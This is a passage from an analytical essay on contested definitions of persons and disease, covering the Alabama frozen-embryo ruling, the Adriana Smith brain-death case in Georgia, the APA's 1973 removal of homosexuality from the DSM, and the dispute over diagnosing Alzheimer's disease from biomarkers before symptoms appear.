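Each step looks modest, but the clinic had already conceded the most disputed point. Once both sides agreed that an embryo was an unborn child, its location did seem a poor reason to deny it protection. The dictionary evidence is weaker, because the 1864 dictionary defined "with child" as pregnant, which does not show that people would have called an embryo in a freezer a child. Justice Greg Cook, dissenting, argued that the statute should keep its 1872 meaning until the legislature changed it. Justice Will Sellers wrote that lawmakers extended the homicide law to unborn children in 2006 to protect them from violence against their mothers, a purpose unrelated to embryos in storage.

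Chief Justice Tom Parker thought the ruling preserved what mattered about the word "child". He wrote that every human being bears God's image, both before and after birth, so destroying an embryo offends God. This view is hard to reconcile with the contracts the couples had signed, which parents could not make about a child. One couple had chosen to have any embryos destroyed after five years in storage, another to donate them to research that would destroy them, and the third to allow experiments on abnormal ones. But the couples had suffered a real loss, and the trial court had also rejected their ordinary negligence claims. Cook would have let those claims continue, which could have protected the embryos without deciding that they were children.

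Several clinics in Alabama stopped IVF treatment within days of the ruling. The Federalist Society's *IVF and the Original Meaning of "Minor Child"* (2024) calls the ruling the first of its kind in the United States and describes how urgently state legislatures looked for ways to protect parents and clinics. Piatt and Goldsmith's *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C.* (2024) reports that infertility affects nearly one person in six, so IVF has many potential users. On 6 March, less than three weeks after the ruling, Alabama's governor signed a law giving IVF providers and patients immunity from lawsuits and prosecution over an embryo's damage or death, without addressing whether an embryo is a child.

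The speed of this exception suggests that most legislators did not think of frozen embryos as children in the ordinary sense. If careless staff at a day nursery caused several children's deaths, no legislature would respond by giving nurseries immunity. But speed alone is weak evidence. Patients in the middle of treatment were demanding help, and a legislator may sincerely believe that embryos are children and still want to save a treatment that helps people have children.

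The law's scope is more revealing, because the immunity extended to negligence. Such a legislator could have protected the normal steps of IVF, including freezing, and still left clinics liable for an unlocked door. Justice Brady Mendheim, who agreed with the result of the ruling, had also noted that when Alabama's abortion ban was under debate, its sponsor told the Senate that it was not meant to affect eggs fertilised in a laboratory, because the woman was not pregnant. The sponsor, at least, seems to have had pregnancy in mind when he spoke of protecting unborn life. The court applied the word "child" to embryos outside the womb, and the legislature then removed most of the legal duties this would have created.

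### Adriana Smith

In February 2025, doctors at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta declared Adriana Smith, a 30-year-old nurse, brain-dead. She was nine weeks pregnant, according to Catholic World Report's *Georgia attorney general* (2025). The hospital kept her on a ventilator and other support so that the fetus could grow. Axios' *Brain-dead pregnant woman kept alive amid abortion law debate* (2025) quotes her mother, April Newkirk, saying the family had been "given no choice".

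Newkirk said hospital officials had told her that Georgia's abortion law required this, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Under Georgia's abortion law, mothers' end-of-life wishes can be overruled* (2025). The law, called the LIFE Act, prohibits most abortions after doctors can detect a heartbeat in the embryo. It also recognises an unborn child as a person.

The ban on abortion probably did not apply. The office of the state's attorney general, Chris Carr, said that nothing in the Act required doctors to keep a woman on life support after brain death, because withdrawing it is not an act "with the purpose to terminate a pregnancy". The bioethicist Thaddeus Pope agreed in Good Morning America (2025). He said that withdrawing support would have caused the fetus to die, but that Georgia's definition of abortion covers only acts done for that purpose. WBHM's *Does Georgia's fetal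 'personhood' law mean a pregnant woman must stay on* reports that Ed Setzler, the state senator who wrote the Act, disagreed with Carr and thought the doctors had acted appropriately. His opinion is evidence of what he wanted the law to do, but it does not change the wording.

Pope suggested that the section on personhood may have worried the hospital more. If the fetus was legally a person, doctors might have feared that they owed it treatment even after their duty to treat Smith had ended. But its personhood would not by itself mean that they had to use her body to provide that treatment. A law can recognise someone as a person without giving them a right to be kept alive by someone else's body, which was Thomson's point about abortion. The Journal-Constitution also mentions Georgia's rules on end-of-life care as a possible reason for the hospital's decision, but such rules normally concern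 living patients, and Smith was legally dead.

No court ruled on this, and Carr's statement was not binding on the courts. Law&Crime reports that state senator Nabilah Islam Parkes asked the governor to request a binding opinion from Carr because the state and the doctors seemed to interpret the law differently. A hospital facing possible prosecution had an obvious reason to choose the cautious reading of the Act, whether or not that reading was correct.

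In Smith's case, the declaration of death ended few of the duties it usually ends. Nobody claimed that she was alive, but because of the fetus, her body stayed in intensive care and her family could not bury her. A living patient could have refused treatment, but Newkirk understood that the family could not refuse it on Smith's behalf once she was dead.

In June doctors delivered Smith's son by caesarean section. *Adriana Smith pregnancy case* records that they withdrew life support days later and that her funeral was that month. By then Newkirk had said that the family intended to continue support until the birth, and she had never said they would end the pregnancy. In WBHM's *A brain-dead woman's pregnancy raises questions about Georgia's abortion law*, she objected that "we should have had a choice."

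## Removing homosexuality from the list of mental disorders

In December 1973 the American Psychiatric Association (APA) removed homosexuality from its official list, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). This revision took people out of a category, whereas brain death and the Alabama ruling on embryos each extended an existing term to more cases. It also wasn't prompted by a new machine. The most important studies were at least sixteen years old by then, and most psychiatrists had ignored them.

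The first edition of the DSM, in 1952, classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, as a "sexual deviation". *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) traces the medical view to the nineteenth century, when doctors began to explain behaviour that priests had called sinful. The German psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing thought people could be born with a disposition to homosexuality, which he considered a congenital disease. Freud wrote that homosexuality "cannot be classified as an illness", but after his death most psychoanalysts decided that it was one, and many blamed inadequate parents for it.

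### What the diagnosis permitted

Illness usually excuses people from blame and entitles them to care. Some early gay organisations accepted the diagnosis because the alternative was moral condemnation. But sex between men was still a crime in most American states, so the diagnosis brought treatment but little relief from blame. Psychoanalysts claimed cures that nobody had properly verified. Doctors also tried electroshock and aversive therapy, which pairs sexual images with something unpleasant. Psychiatric News states that there is no valid proof that any such method can change a person's basic orientation.

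The label also affected people who never saw a psychiatrist. Time's 1974 report *The Sexes an Instant Cure* says gay people believed the label had long been used to deny them housing, jobs, custody of their children and the right to immigrate.

Boutilier, a Canadian who moved to the United States in 1955 at the age of 21, was later deported partly because of a diagnosis. When he applied for citizenship in 1963, he disclosed an arrest on a sodomy charge that a court had dismissed. The government asked for his full sexual history and passed it to the Public Health Service, whose doctors certified that he had been a "psychopathic personality, sexual deviate" when he arrived. The law barred such people from entering. His own two psychiatrists agreed that he was homosexual but denied that this made him a psychopathic personality. In *Boutilier v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1967),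 a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his deportation, reasoning that the test was what Congress had intended, "not what differing psychiatrists may think". The government could therefore use a medical certificate against him that he could not rebut with medical opinion.

### Evidence from outside the clinic

Psychiatrists had based their view of homosexuality mainly on patients, and sometimes on prisoners. The sex researcher Alfred Kinsey, whom the dissenting judges in Boutilier's case quoted at length, compared this to estimating how common tuberculosis is by counting cases in a sanatorium. Kinsey and his colleagues interviewed thousands of people who were not psychiatric patients. In 1948 they estimated that at least 37 per cent of American men had had a homosexual experience leading to orgasm after the start of adolescence.

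This figure counts anyone with a single experience, so it does not show how many men were homosexual. Kinsey's better-known figure of 10 per cent is also too high, and Drescher gives current estimates of 1 to 4 per cent. In any case, a condition can be common and still be a disease, as tooth decay is. The stronger evidence against the psychiatrists' position was Kinsey's finding that most people with unconventional sexual histories were living satisfactory lives.

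In 1955 the Group for the Advancement of Psychiatry called persistent homosexual behaviour in an adult "a symptom of a severe emotional disorder". Evelyn Hooker, a psychologist in Los Angeles, tested that position. For *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual* (Hooker, 1957), she looked for men living ordinary lives outside clinics and prisons. The Mattachine Society, an early gay organisation, supplied volunteers and persuaded their friends to take part. She matched 30 homosexual men with 30 heterosexual men of similar age, education and IQ, and found most of the heterosexual men through community organisations.

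All 60 men took the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. Many clinicians then thought it the best way to assess a whole personality, and some used it to diagnose homosexuality. Hooker removed all identifying details except age from the records, put them in random order and gave them to two experts. The experts rated each man's adjustment from 1 (superior) to 5 (maladjusted). One rated 22 of the homosexual men and 23 of the heterosexual men as average or better. The other gave such ratings to 22 of the homosexual men and 19 of the heterosexual men.

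Hooker then showed two experts the matched pairs and asked which record in each came from the homosexual man. One was right in 17 of the 30 pairs and the other in 18, and guessing would have produced about 15. A third expert rated stories the men had told about pictures. This part was not fully blind, because most of the homosexual men had revealed their orientation in at least one story. The expert said of one man, "If you want proof that a homosexual can be normal, this record does it." Again, the groups did not differ significantly.

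The study cannot show whether mental illness was more or less common among gay men than among others, because Hooker did not have a random sample and had excluded men in therapy and five others from each group who seemed considerably disturbed. She replied that she was asking whether homosexuality was necessarily a symptom of pathology, and that one healthy gay man would be enough to show that it was not. She was right, so the sampling is much less of a problem than it first appears.

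The inkblot test is a greater weakness, since the two experts gave the same rating to only 19 of the 60 men. If the test measures adjustment badly, it may have missed real differences. But psychiatrists who diagnosed homosexuality from inkblots could hardly use this objection. They could still say, as Hooker recognised, that the pathology was confined to the men's sexual lives, or that homosexuality was the pathology, however well a man managed everything else. No test of adjustment could refute the last claim, because it is about what should count as a disorder.

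### Protest, a definition and a vote

*Homosexuality and American Psychiatry* (Bayer, 1987) describes how local gay activists used the APA's 1970 annual meeting in San Francisco to challenge the profession. They disrupted a talk on aversive conditioning, according to *The weight of harm*, and protested again the next year. The APA then gave activists a place on the programme. At the 1972 meeting a gay psychiatrist, John Fryer, spoke in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" because he feared for his career.

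Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist who worked on the manual, attended a secret meeting of gay colleagues. Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*, report that he came to see them as underdogs and wanted to help them. He then looked for what the disorders in the manual had in common. Spitzer (1973), in *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance*, proposed that a condition is a psychiatric disorder only if it regularly causes subjective distress or is regularly associated with general impairment in social functioning. Many homosexual people were satisfied with their orientation and functioned well, so homosexuality by itself did not qualify.

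Spitzer's opponents could reply that being unable to function heterosexually was an impairment in itself. He answered that if falling short of an ideal in one area of life were enough to count as a disorder, the manual would also have to list celibacy, vegetarianism, racism and religious fanaticism. This argument is strong because it requires only that psychiatrists treat homosexuality as they already treated other unusual ways of living.

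However, Spitzer may have chosen this definition to produce the result he wanted, since by his own account every other disorder in the manual met it, except perhaps some mild sexual deviations. He also avoided saying that homosexuality was normal or as valuable as heterosexuality, so psychiatrists who disagreed about that could support the same proposal, much as people with incompatible concepts of death later supported the 1981 statute.

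Accounts differ on how the proposal reached the board. Drescher writes that the committee responsible for the manual agreed with Spitzer, while Zachar and Kendler say he expected to lose there and went to other committees instead. On 15 December 1973 the trustees approved the proposal with 13 votes in favour, two abstentions and four members absent. That month they also approved a *Position Statement on Homosexuality and Civil Rights*, written by Spitzer. It declared that homosexuality by itself implied no impairment in judgement or reliability, and condemned discrimination in employment, housing and licensing.

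Psychoanalysts led by Charles Socarides and Irving Bieber demanded a vote of the whole membership. In April, Schmeck (1974) reported in *Psychiatrists Approve Change on Homosexuals* that 5,854 members had voted for the trustees' decision and 3,810 against, with 367 abstentions. This meant that 58 per cent of those who returned a ballot supported the trustees. Based on the 17,910 eligible voters reported by Kihss (1974) in *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness*, turnout was about 56 per cent, not the quarter that opponents later claimed. The opponents had a better complaint about a letter urging members to uphold the decision, because the association's leaders had signed it but a gay rights organisation had thought of it and paid for it.

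Critics of psychiatry have used the vote ever since as proof that diagnosis is a matter of opinion. Zachar and Kendler compare it with astronomers' 2006 vote that Pluto was not a planet. In both cases, people could agree on the facts and still need to choose a definition. They also note that classification affects gay people in a way it cannot affect Pluto, because living as a gay person is a different experience where doctors call it a disorder.

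### Distress, disability and dysfunction

The trustees had replaced the old diagnosis with a narrower one, "sexual orientation disturbance", for people attracted to their own sex who were disturbed by this or wanted to change it. The manual's third edition, DSM-III, renamed it "ego-dystonic homosexuality" in 1980 and limited it to people who wanted to become more heterosexual and found their homosexual arousal persistently distressing. Under either diagnosis, therapists who tried to change people's orientation could still say they were treating a disorder.

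Neither version of the diagnosis applied to heterosexuals who were distressed because they wished to be gay, though it should have if the distress itself was the disorder. Critics also asked whether people unhappy about their race or height were mentally ill. Spitzer himself argued in *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* (1981) that the real dispute was over a value judgement about heterosexuality. The APA dropped the remaining diagnosis in 1987.

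The World Health Organization followed a similar course. In 1990 it approved a new edition of its International Classification of Diseases that no longer listed homosexuality as a disorder but included "ego-dystonic sexual orientation", a diagnosis that could in principle apply to any orientation. The next edition, which took effect in January 2022, dropped that diagnosis.

Spitzer led the work on DSM-III, which for the first time gave a general definition of mental disorder. The definition kept distress and disability as the typical signs of a disorder. It required clinicians to infer that something in the person's behaviour, mind or body was not working properly, and it excluded conditions that were only a conflict between an individual and society.

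An older diagnosis shows why the definition needed these additions. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, described "drapetomania", a supposed disease of the mind that made enslaved people run away. His methods for preventing it included whipping people who seemed sulky. In the years before 1973, critics of psychiatry were citing the diagnosis as an example of medical excess. Spitzer's 1973 definition does not clearly rule it out, because people who kept trying to escape were surely distressed, and a slaveholder would have said that they functioned badly in society. The 1980 definition excludes drapetomania because slavery caused the distress and the conflict was with the slaveholders. But it relies on the idea of a mind that is not working properly, which DSM-III did not explain.

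### Two theories of what makes a condition a disease

In the 1970s, the philosopher Christopher Boorse tried to define disease without value judgements. His account starts with a reference class, such as all members of a species of the same sex and age group. The normal function of an organ or process is the contribution it typically makes, within that class, to an individual's survival and reproduction. A disease is an internal state that reduces one or more of these functions below the efficiency typical of the class.

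Drapetomania fails this test. Wanting to escape captivity and violence does not show that any part of the mind is working less efficiently than usual, and that desire often helps people survive. This holds even if few enslaved people fled, because Boorse measures how well the parts of an organism work, not how common a behaviour is.

Homosexuality is a harder case for Boorse. If one function of sexual desire is to contribute to reproduction, exclusive attraction to one's own sex plausibly contributes less than is typical. On his account, it might then be a disease even in someone who is happy and successful. Socarides made a cruder argument like this when he told Time that men and women "are programmed to mate with the opposite sex".

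Boorse would have denied that this justified treating anyone. He reserved "illness" for diseases that are bad for the person who has them and give her a claim to treatment. A vasectomy also puts a man below the typical level of reproductive function, but he usually wants that. The APA could therefore have called homosexuality a disease in Boorse's sense without implying that anyone should cure it. But insurers, employers and immigration officials also used the manual's categories, and they would probably have ignored the distinction between disease and illness.

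The strongest objection to Boorse is that statistics cannot determine which reference classes to use, as the philosopher Elselijn Kingma argued in 2007. If researchers compared homosexual men only with one another, the men's sexual desire would function typically. Boorse can answer that males and females differ in biological design while homosexual and heterosexual men do not, but his theory was supposed to settle whether orientation is a difference in design or a defect. If people choose the classes partly because they already regard some differences as normal, the theory is less free of values than Boorse claims.

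Jerome Wakefield, who proposed his theory in 1992, accepted that values are part of the concept. On his view a disorder is a "harmful dysfunction", and a condition has to meet two requirements:

1. It harms the person, or deprives her of a benefit, by the standards of her culture.
2. It results from the failure of some internal mechanism to do what it evolved to do, meaning to produce the effect that explains why the mechanism exists.

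Drapetomania might meet the harm requirement if slaveholders set the standards, since they claimed that slavery was good for the enslaved. It fails the dysfunction requirement, because no mechanism is failing in a person who flees a captor. Cartwright thus made a factual mistake about minds as well as a moral one about slavery. The theory has the attractive feature that a whole society can share a vicious standard of harm and still be wrong about who is ill.

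Wakefield's theory gives a less stable answer on homosexuality. Nobody knows whether exclusive homosexuality involves the failure of an evolved mechanism. If it does, the diagnosis depends on whether the culture considers it harmful, and that judgment has changed greatly since 1952. The same man could then have had a disorder in his youth and none in old age, though nothing about him had changed. Wakefield can reply that harm caused only by other people's hostility should not count, but a culture may regard childlessness or a same-sex relationship as a harm in itself.

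The more serious difficulty is that scientists rarely know what a mental mechanism evolved to do. Researchers can show what the heart is for by studying how it pumps, but the evolutionary history of sexual attraction has left much less evidence. Psychiatrists in 1973 would have had to guess, and they could easily have mistaken their own sense of what was proper for what evolution had produced.

### Was it a correction or a change of values?

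One can read the 1973 decision as the correction of a factual error. On this reading, the moral purpose of the concept "mental disorder" is to identify people who suffer or cannot cope, so that others help rather than blame them. Psychiatrists had believed that all homosexual people belonged in this group because most of those they met were in trouble. When they looked outside the clinic, they found many who did not belong in it, so they stopped applying the concept to homosexuality without changing its purpose.

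On the other reading, values changed first and psychiatrists then found a definition to match. By 1973, Kinsey's figures had been available for 25 years and Hooker's results for 16. The new factors after 1970 were protests, younger leaders and acquaintance with gay colleagues. Psychiatrists also could not determine from the evidence whether heterosexuality was part of mental health. A psychiatrist in 1957 could have accepted every number in Hooker's paper and still called all 30 gay men in it disordered without contradicting himself.

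The late timing supports this second reading less than it seems to. It explains why psychiatrists began to listen, but they may still have had good reasons for their conclusion. The protests also produced evidence. While gay psychiatrists had to hide their sexuality, their colleagues mainly recognised homosexuality in patients, so the stigma helped preserve the biased sample on which the diagnosis depended. A successful doctor who said he was gay was a counterexample of the kind Hooker had asked for.

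The history of the immigration rule better supports the second reading. In August 1979 the Surgeon General told government doctors to stop certifying homosexuality as a mental defect or disease. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum Opinion for the Acting Commissioner, Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1979) concluded that he could not redefine a term to which Congress had given a specific meaning, and that officials had to keep excluding homosexual people without the doctors' help. Congress removed the exclusion only in 1990. Lawmakers acting on a medical finding would have had good reason to reconsider when doctors withdrew it, so they had apparently used the word "disease" to express disapproval.

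The diagnosis had therefore both marked out people who supposedly needed help and enforced a norm about how people should live. Hooker's evidence was enough to undermine the idea that people needed help simply because they were homosexual. To give up enforcing the norm, psychiatrists also had to decide that health did not require being heterosexual, which Spitzer later acknowledged was a value judgement. But the decision fitted values they already applied to celibate people and eccentrics. In Hopster's terms, the old diagnosis looks like a misalignment, because psychiatrists had confidently applied it in a way that many of them rejected once they had to defend it.

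### The next manual

The APA is planning a successor to the current edition, DSM-5, and set out its ideas in five papers in January 2026. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that the new model will have four domains: the context of a person's life, diagnoses, biological factors including biomarkers, and features that occur across several diagnoses. According to Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026), the work was still under way in May.

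The title of one of the five papers, which Psychiatric Times lists among its references, is a question about whether functioning and quality of life are "essential elements of a complete psychiatric diagnosis". This reopens part of the question Spitzer answered in 1973. If clinicians recorded functioning separately from the diagnosis, they could describe more precisely how a disorder affects someone's life, but they would need another way to exclude conditions that leave most people content and able to cope. Biomarkers alone could not do this, because a measurable difference between two brains does not show that either is disordered.

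## Calling people ill before they have symptoms

Tests can detect the proteins that mark Alzheimer's disease, and in 2024 an American workgroup proposed that one abnormal result is enough for a diagnosis. Under this definition, a person can have Alzheimer's disease for fifteen years while their memory remains good, and then die of something else.

### From a kind of dementia to a process in the brain

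When Alois Alzheimer described the disease in 1907, he connected a patient's dementia with deposits he had found in her brain after death. Pathologists still look for two kinds: plaques, which are clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta between the nerve cells, and tangles, which are twisted fibres of the protein tau inside them. For most of the twentieth century nobody could see either in a living patient. In *Biomarkers, diagnosis, and the meaning of disease*, Terman (2026) describes the doctor's task at the time as recognising the dementia, ruling out other causes and supporting the patient. Under criteria from 1984, doctors could call a diagnosis based on symptoms "probable". According to *Prevalence of Biologically vs Clinically Defined Alzheimer Spectrum Entities*, a definite diagnosis also required plaques and tangles, which usually meant waiting for an autopsy.

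The symptoms and the deposits often did not occur together. Some people died with many plaques and tangles but no dementia, and others had typical symptoms from another cause. Early trials of antibodies against amyloid recruited patients by their symptoms. *Revised criteria for the diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30 per cent of these patients had normal amyloid scans, so they did not have the disease the trials were meant to treat.

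In 2007 the International Working Group (IWG), a group of dementia specialists, proposed that doctors use biomarkers to support a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease in patients who already had cognitive problems. This was a better test for the same disease. In *NIA-AA Research Framework*, Jack, Bennett and colleagues (2018) redefined the disease for research purposes, so that anyone whose biomarkers showed both amyloid and abnormal tau had it, with or without symptoms. *Prevalence of Biologically vs Clinically Defined Alzheimer Spectrum Entities* estimates that at age 85 the disease defined this way is three times as common as the clinical diagnosis, mostly because it includes people who feel well.

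By 2024 regulators had approved the first drugs that remove amyloid, and some blood tests had become about as accurate as tests of spinal fluid. In response, a workgroup convened by the Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, published *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), which no longer required separate evidence of both amyloid and tau. The association's *diagnostic criteria guidelines* page describes the new criteria as intended for clinical use as well as research. A 2023 draft had met strong opposition, and the review *Alzheimer's disease* reports that the workgroup then modified it slightly and stated that it was not a set of clinical practice guidelines.

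### What the tests measure

The workgroup uses the name "Core 1" for the tests that change early. For an amyloid PET scan, the patient receives an injection of a weakly radioactive tracer that sticks to plaques, and the scanner shows how much tracer has collected in the brain. Doctors can also measure amyloid and tau in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. The most accurate blood tests measure p-tau217, a fragment of tau with a phosphate group attached at one place. Nerve cells may release p-tau217 in reaction to plaques, which would explain why its level becomes abnormal at about the same time as the amyloid scan.

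Core 2 tests, mainly tau PET, detect the tangles themselves. They become abnormal later, closer to the first symptoms.

Under the 2024 criteria, doctors can diagnose Alzheimer's disease from one abnormal Core 1 result if the test is accurate enough. A tau scan can then show how far the disease has advanced. At stage A, amyloid is present but the tau scan shows no tangles. At stage B, the scan shows tangles only in the inner part of the temporal lobe, which is important for memory. Stages C and D mean moderate and large amounts of tau in the outer layer of the brain. Doctors record symptoms on a separate scale from 1 (none) to 6 (severe dementia). Someone with a positive amyloid scan, a clear tau scan and no symptoms has stage 1A Alzheimer's disease.

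Pathologists require both plaques and tangles for a diagnosis, so the workgroup had to show that a test for one is a good guide to the other. It looked at 4,637 people who had symptoms before they died and at least a moderate density of plaques, roughly the level an amyloid scan can detect. Of these, 95 per cent also had enough tangles to meet the pathologists' standard. Among people with that density of plaques but no symptoms, the figure was 74 per cent in one collection of brains and 87 per cent in another. A positive scan is thus a good guide to tangles in patients with dementia. But among people who feel well, about 13 to 26 per cent of those with a positive scan would not yet have the disease by the older standard.

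Jack and colleagues reply that these people would very probably meet the standard if they lived long enough. They cite 34 people who had a positive scan while they were well, later developed symptoms and had an autopsy. Of these, 32 met the standard. This is weak support because the workgroup chose only people who had gone on to develop symptoms, so the result provides little evidence about those who stayed well.

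Errors in the test also matter more when doctors test healthy people. The workgroup requires an accuracy of at least 90 per cent in the population for which doctors will use the test. Suppose a blood test is right for 90 per cent of people with amyloid and 90 per cent of those without it, and that 200 of every 1,000 people tested have amyloid. The test would correctly identify 180 of the 200, but it would also be positive for 80 of the other 800. Nearly a third of people with a positive result would have no amyloid.

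### Already ill, or at risk

The IWG answered in the same year with *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct* (Dubois, Villain and colleagues, 2024). The paper, written by 46 experts from 17 countries according to MDedge, still requires symptoms. A patient has Alzheimer's disease if she has a typical pattern of cognitive problems and biomarkers that support the diagnosis. Most people with abnormal biomarkers and normal cognition are "at risk". A small number are "presymptomatic", because they will almost certainly develop symptoms. They include people with certain rare mutations, people with Down syndrome, and those whose scans show both amyloid and widespread tau in the cortex.

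The IWG's main reason is that most healthy people with amyloid never become demented. In one set of research cohorts, only 17 per cent of those with amyloid alone developed even mild impairment within six years. The group saw no benefit in telling such people that they have Alzheimer's disease, and it feared psychological and social harm. It also expected the same reasoning to extend to other abnormal proteins, which many old brains contain. If a test for each becomes available, a healthy person of 80 could be diagnosed with three brain diseases at once.

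Jack and colleagues accept that many people with abnormal biomarkers will never have symptoms, but they attribute this to death from other causes. The process usually starts after 60 and takes 15 to 20 years or more to produce symptoms, and many people die before then. People with Down syndrome produce too much amyloid from birth and reach the same stage in their fifties, when few other things kill them, and about 95 per cent of them develop dementia. Jack and colleagues conclude that the process is never benign and that a person's remaining life expectancy should not determine whether she has a disease.

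The last point is persuasive, since a slow cancer in a man of 90 is still a cancer, even if he is certain to die of heart failure first. But the process may not be the same in everybody. The IWG argues that people with Down syndrome or a rare mutation are a poor guide to everyone else, because other genes, lifestyle and other brain diseases have a larger effect on whether amyloid leads to dementia in ordinary old age. If so, some people with amyloid would stay well even if they lived to 110, and nobody can yet identify them.

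Both sides also use cancer as an analogy. The workgroup observes that oncologists diagnose tumours long before symptoms appear, and the IWG answers that those tumours grow along a fairly predictable course. Prostate cancer doesn't fully support either argument. Many men have a form that will never harm them. Doctors have usually still called it cancer, but some urologists now want to drop the word for the mildest cases because it frightens men into operations they do not need.

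Alzheimer originally described both dementia and changes in the brain, and part of the dispute is about whether his name should apply to the brain changes themselves or only to the two together. Guidelines for pathologists in 2012 separated the brain changes from the dementia. Dubois and colleagues read them as reserving "Alzheimer disease" for the combination, while the American workgroup uses the name for the brain changes, whether or not the person has dementia. Philosophers disagree in a similar way about disease in general. *Preclinical Disease or Risk Factor?* finds the American position close to Boorse's account of disease as impaired biological function. It places the IWG nearer to Lennart Nordenfelt, who defines health as the ability to pursue one's vital goals and a disease as a condition that tends to reduce that ability.

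The 30 per cent of trial participants with normal scans show that symptoms alone are not enough for a diagnosis. The IWG accepts this, so the finding does not help to decide between the two positions. The workgroup needs a separate argument that symptoms are unnecessary.

The best argument for diagnosing Alzheimer's before symptoms appear is that drugs may need to act early, because many nerve cells are already dead by the time memory fails. Sperling (2026), in *Alzheimer's Disease Begins Years Before Symptoms*, says recognizing the early phase is essential for developing such drugs. Yet doctors prescribe statins to people with high cholesterol to prevent heart attacks, without having to tell them they already have heart disease. The IWG makes this comparison too, and supports trials in healthy people with amyloid.

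The definition of Alzheimer's disease could affect what researchers accept as proof that a drug works. If the disease is the presence of amyloid, a drug that clears amyloid treats it by definition, even if no patient's memory improves. Dubois and colleagues give the example of gantenerumab, an antibody that at a high dose cleared about as much amyloid as an approved drug but did not help patients. They fear that regulators would be most tempted to accept amyloid clearance as proof in healthy people, because a benefit to memory might take many years to appear. Five of the American workgroup's twenty authors were employees of drug companies, according to its own disclosures, and the workgroup had sought a balance of academic and industry members. Their employers' interest in a larger market is a reason to demand evidence that drugs help patients as well as clear plaques, though it does not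 make the definition wrong.

### A positive test at 70

Suppose a woman of 70 has a normal memory, a positive amyloid scan and a clear tau scan. In one published model, the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia is 29.3 per cent for a woman of 65 with amyloid alone and 8.4 per cent for a woman of 90, who has fewer years left in which to develop it. At 70 the risk should be slightly below 29.3 per cent, or roughly one in four. For a man of 65 with amyloid alone it is 21.9 per cent, about 1.7 times the risk of roughly 13 per cent for a man without amyloid.

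The danger is also fairly distant. JPND (2018), a European research programme, reports from the same study that a 65-year-old with amyloid has a 2.5 per cent risk of Alzheimer's dementia within ten years.

A doctor using the American criteria could tell the 70-year-old woman that she has stage 1A Alzheimer's disease. She would be at risk of symptoms but not, in the workgroup's words, "at risk for a disease" she already has. A doctor following the IWG would tell her that she does not have Alzheimer's disease but is more likely than other women her age to develop it. Both doctors could show her the same figures and would probably advise her to control her blood pressure and stay active.

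Her outlook would be much worse if the second scan had shown tau throughout the cortex. In a large analysis cited by Jack and colleagues, people with amyloid alone progressed to dementia at 1.5 times the rate of people with neither protein, while those who also had tau in the cortex progressed at about 40 times the rate of people with neither. With that scan result, the IWG would call her presymptomatic and the Americans would put her at stage 1C or 1D, so the two definitions come closest to agreeing when the prognosis is clearest.

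The workgroup gives a risk that sounds much worse, estimating that nearly half of people newly diagnosed in their mid-seventies will develop symptoms. But this estimate counts mild symptoms as well as dementia, and some of the people it covers may already have tangles. The model's figures are for dementia in people with amyloid and no other sign of damage. Both estimates can be roughly right, and a patient who hears only one may badly misjudge her chances.

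Neither group would have recommended the scan outside a research study. *Provider and patient perspectives on the diagnosis and treatment of Alzheimer's disease* notes that both consider clinical diagnosis appropriate only once there are symptoms. The workgroup distinguishes between what doctors can diagnose and what they should. Its definition is unusual because people who meet it have a serious disease that the workgroup advises doctors not to look for before symptoms appear. The IWG doubts that this advice will be followed, since companies have begun to sell blood tests directly to consumers.

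### What happens when people are told

Studies of how people react to learning their test results have been more reassuring than many doctors expected. In 2020 Joshua Grill and colleagues reported on older people with normal cognition who had learned the result of an amyloid scan while applying for a prevention trial, about 1,200 with elevated amyloid and about 500 without. Those with elevated amyloid worried slightly more about Alzheimer's disease afterwards, but in the short term they did not become more depressed, anxious or suicidal.

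These were volunteers who wanted to know, and the researchers had excluded people who seemed too vulnerable. They also prepared participants carefully and explained that elevated amyloid is a risk, not the disease itself. Dubois and colleagues stress that safe disclosure includes this distinction. The reassuring evidence therefore comes from people who received something like the IWG's message. It does not show how a healthy person reacts when a doctor says "you have Alzheimer's disease", still less when she reads it in an email from a testing company.

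Knowing about a risk can also change how people see themselves. Tara Lineweaver and colleagues studied healthy older people who carried APOE4, a gene variant that makes Alzheimer's disease more likely. In their 2014 paper, carriers who knew their result rated their memory as worse than carriers who did not know, and did worse on a test of verbal memory. Both groups had the variant, so the knowledge probably made the difference, perhaps by making people anxious or readier to notice ordinary lapses. A doctor who later tested a carrier who knew might take the lower score as the first symptom of the disease.

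In the United States the result can also affect insurance. Health insurers cannot turn someone away because of an existing condition, but long-term care insurers generally can. The federal law against genetic discrimination does not cover an amyloid scan, because it is not a genetic test. With the same scan result, an applicant might truthfully answer "no" to a question about Alzheimer's disease under the IWG's definition but have to answer "yes" under the American one.

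### Treatment before symptoms

When the 2024 criteria appeared, no blood test for Alzheimer's disease had regulatory approval. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first in May 2025, for patients with symptoms. In September 2026, *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (Redacción Médica, 2026) described a p-tau217 test from Roche and Eli Lilly that also identifies amyloid in people with cognitive impairment. For healthy people the tests are still a research tool, though this may change. *Lilly to present Alzheimer's disease diagnostic and therapeutic research at AAIC 2026* (Eli Lilly, 2026) reported that p-tau217 tests were comparable to amyloid scans at confirming Alzheimer's pathology in people without impairment. Eli Lilly sells an amyloid-clearing drug and is helping to develop the test, so independent confirmation would be stronger evidence.

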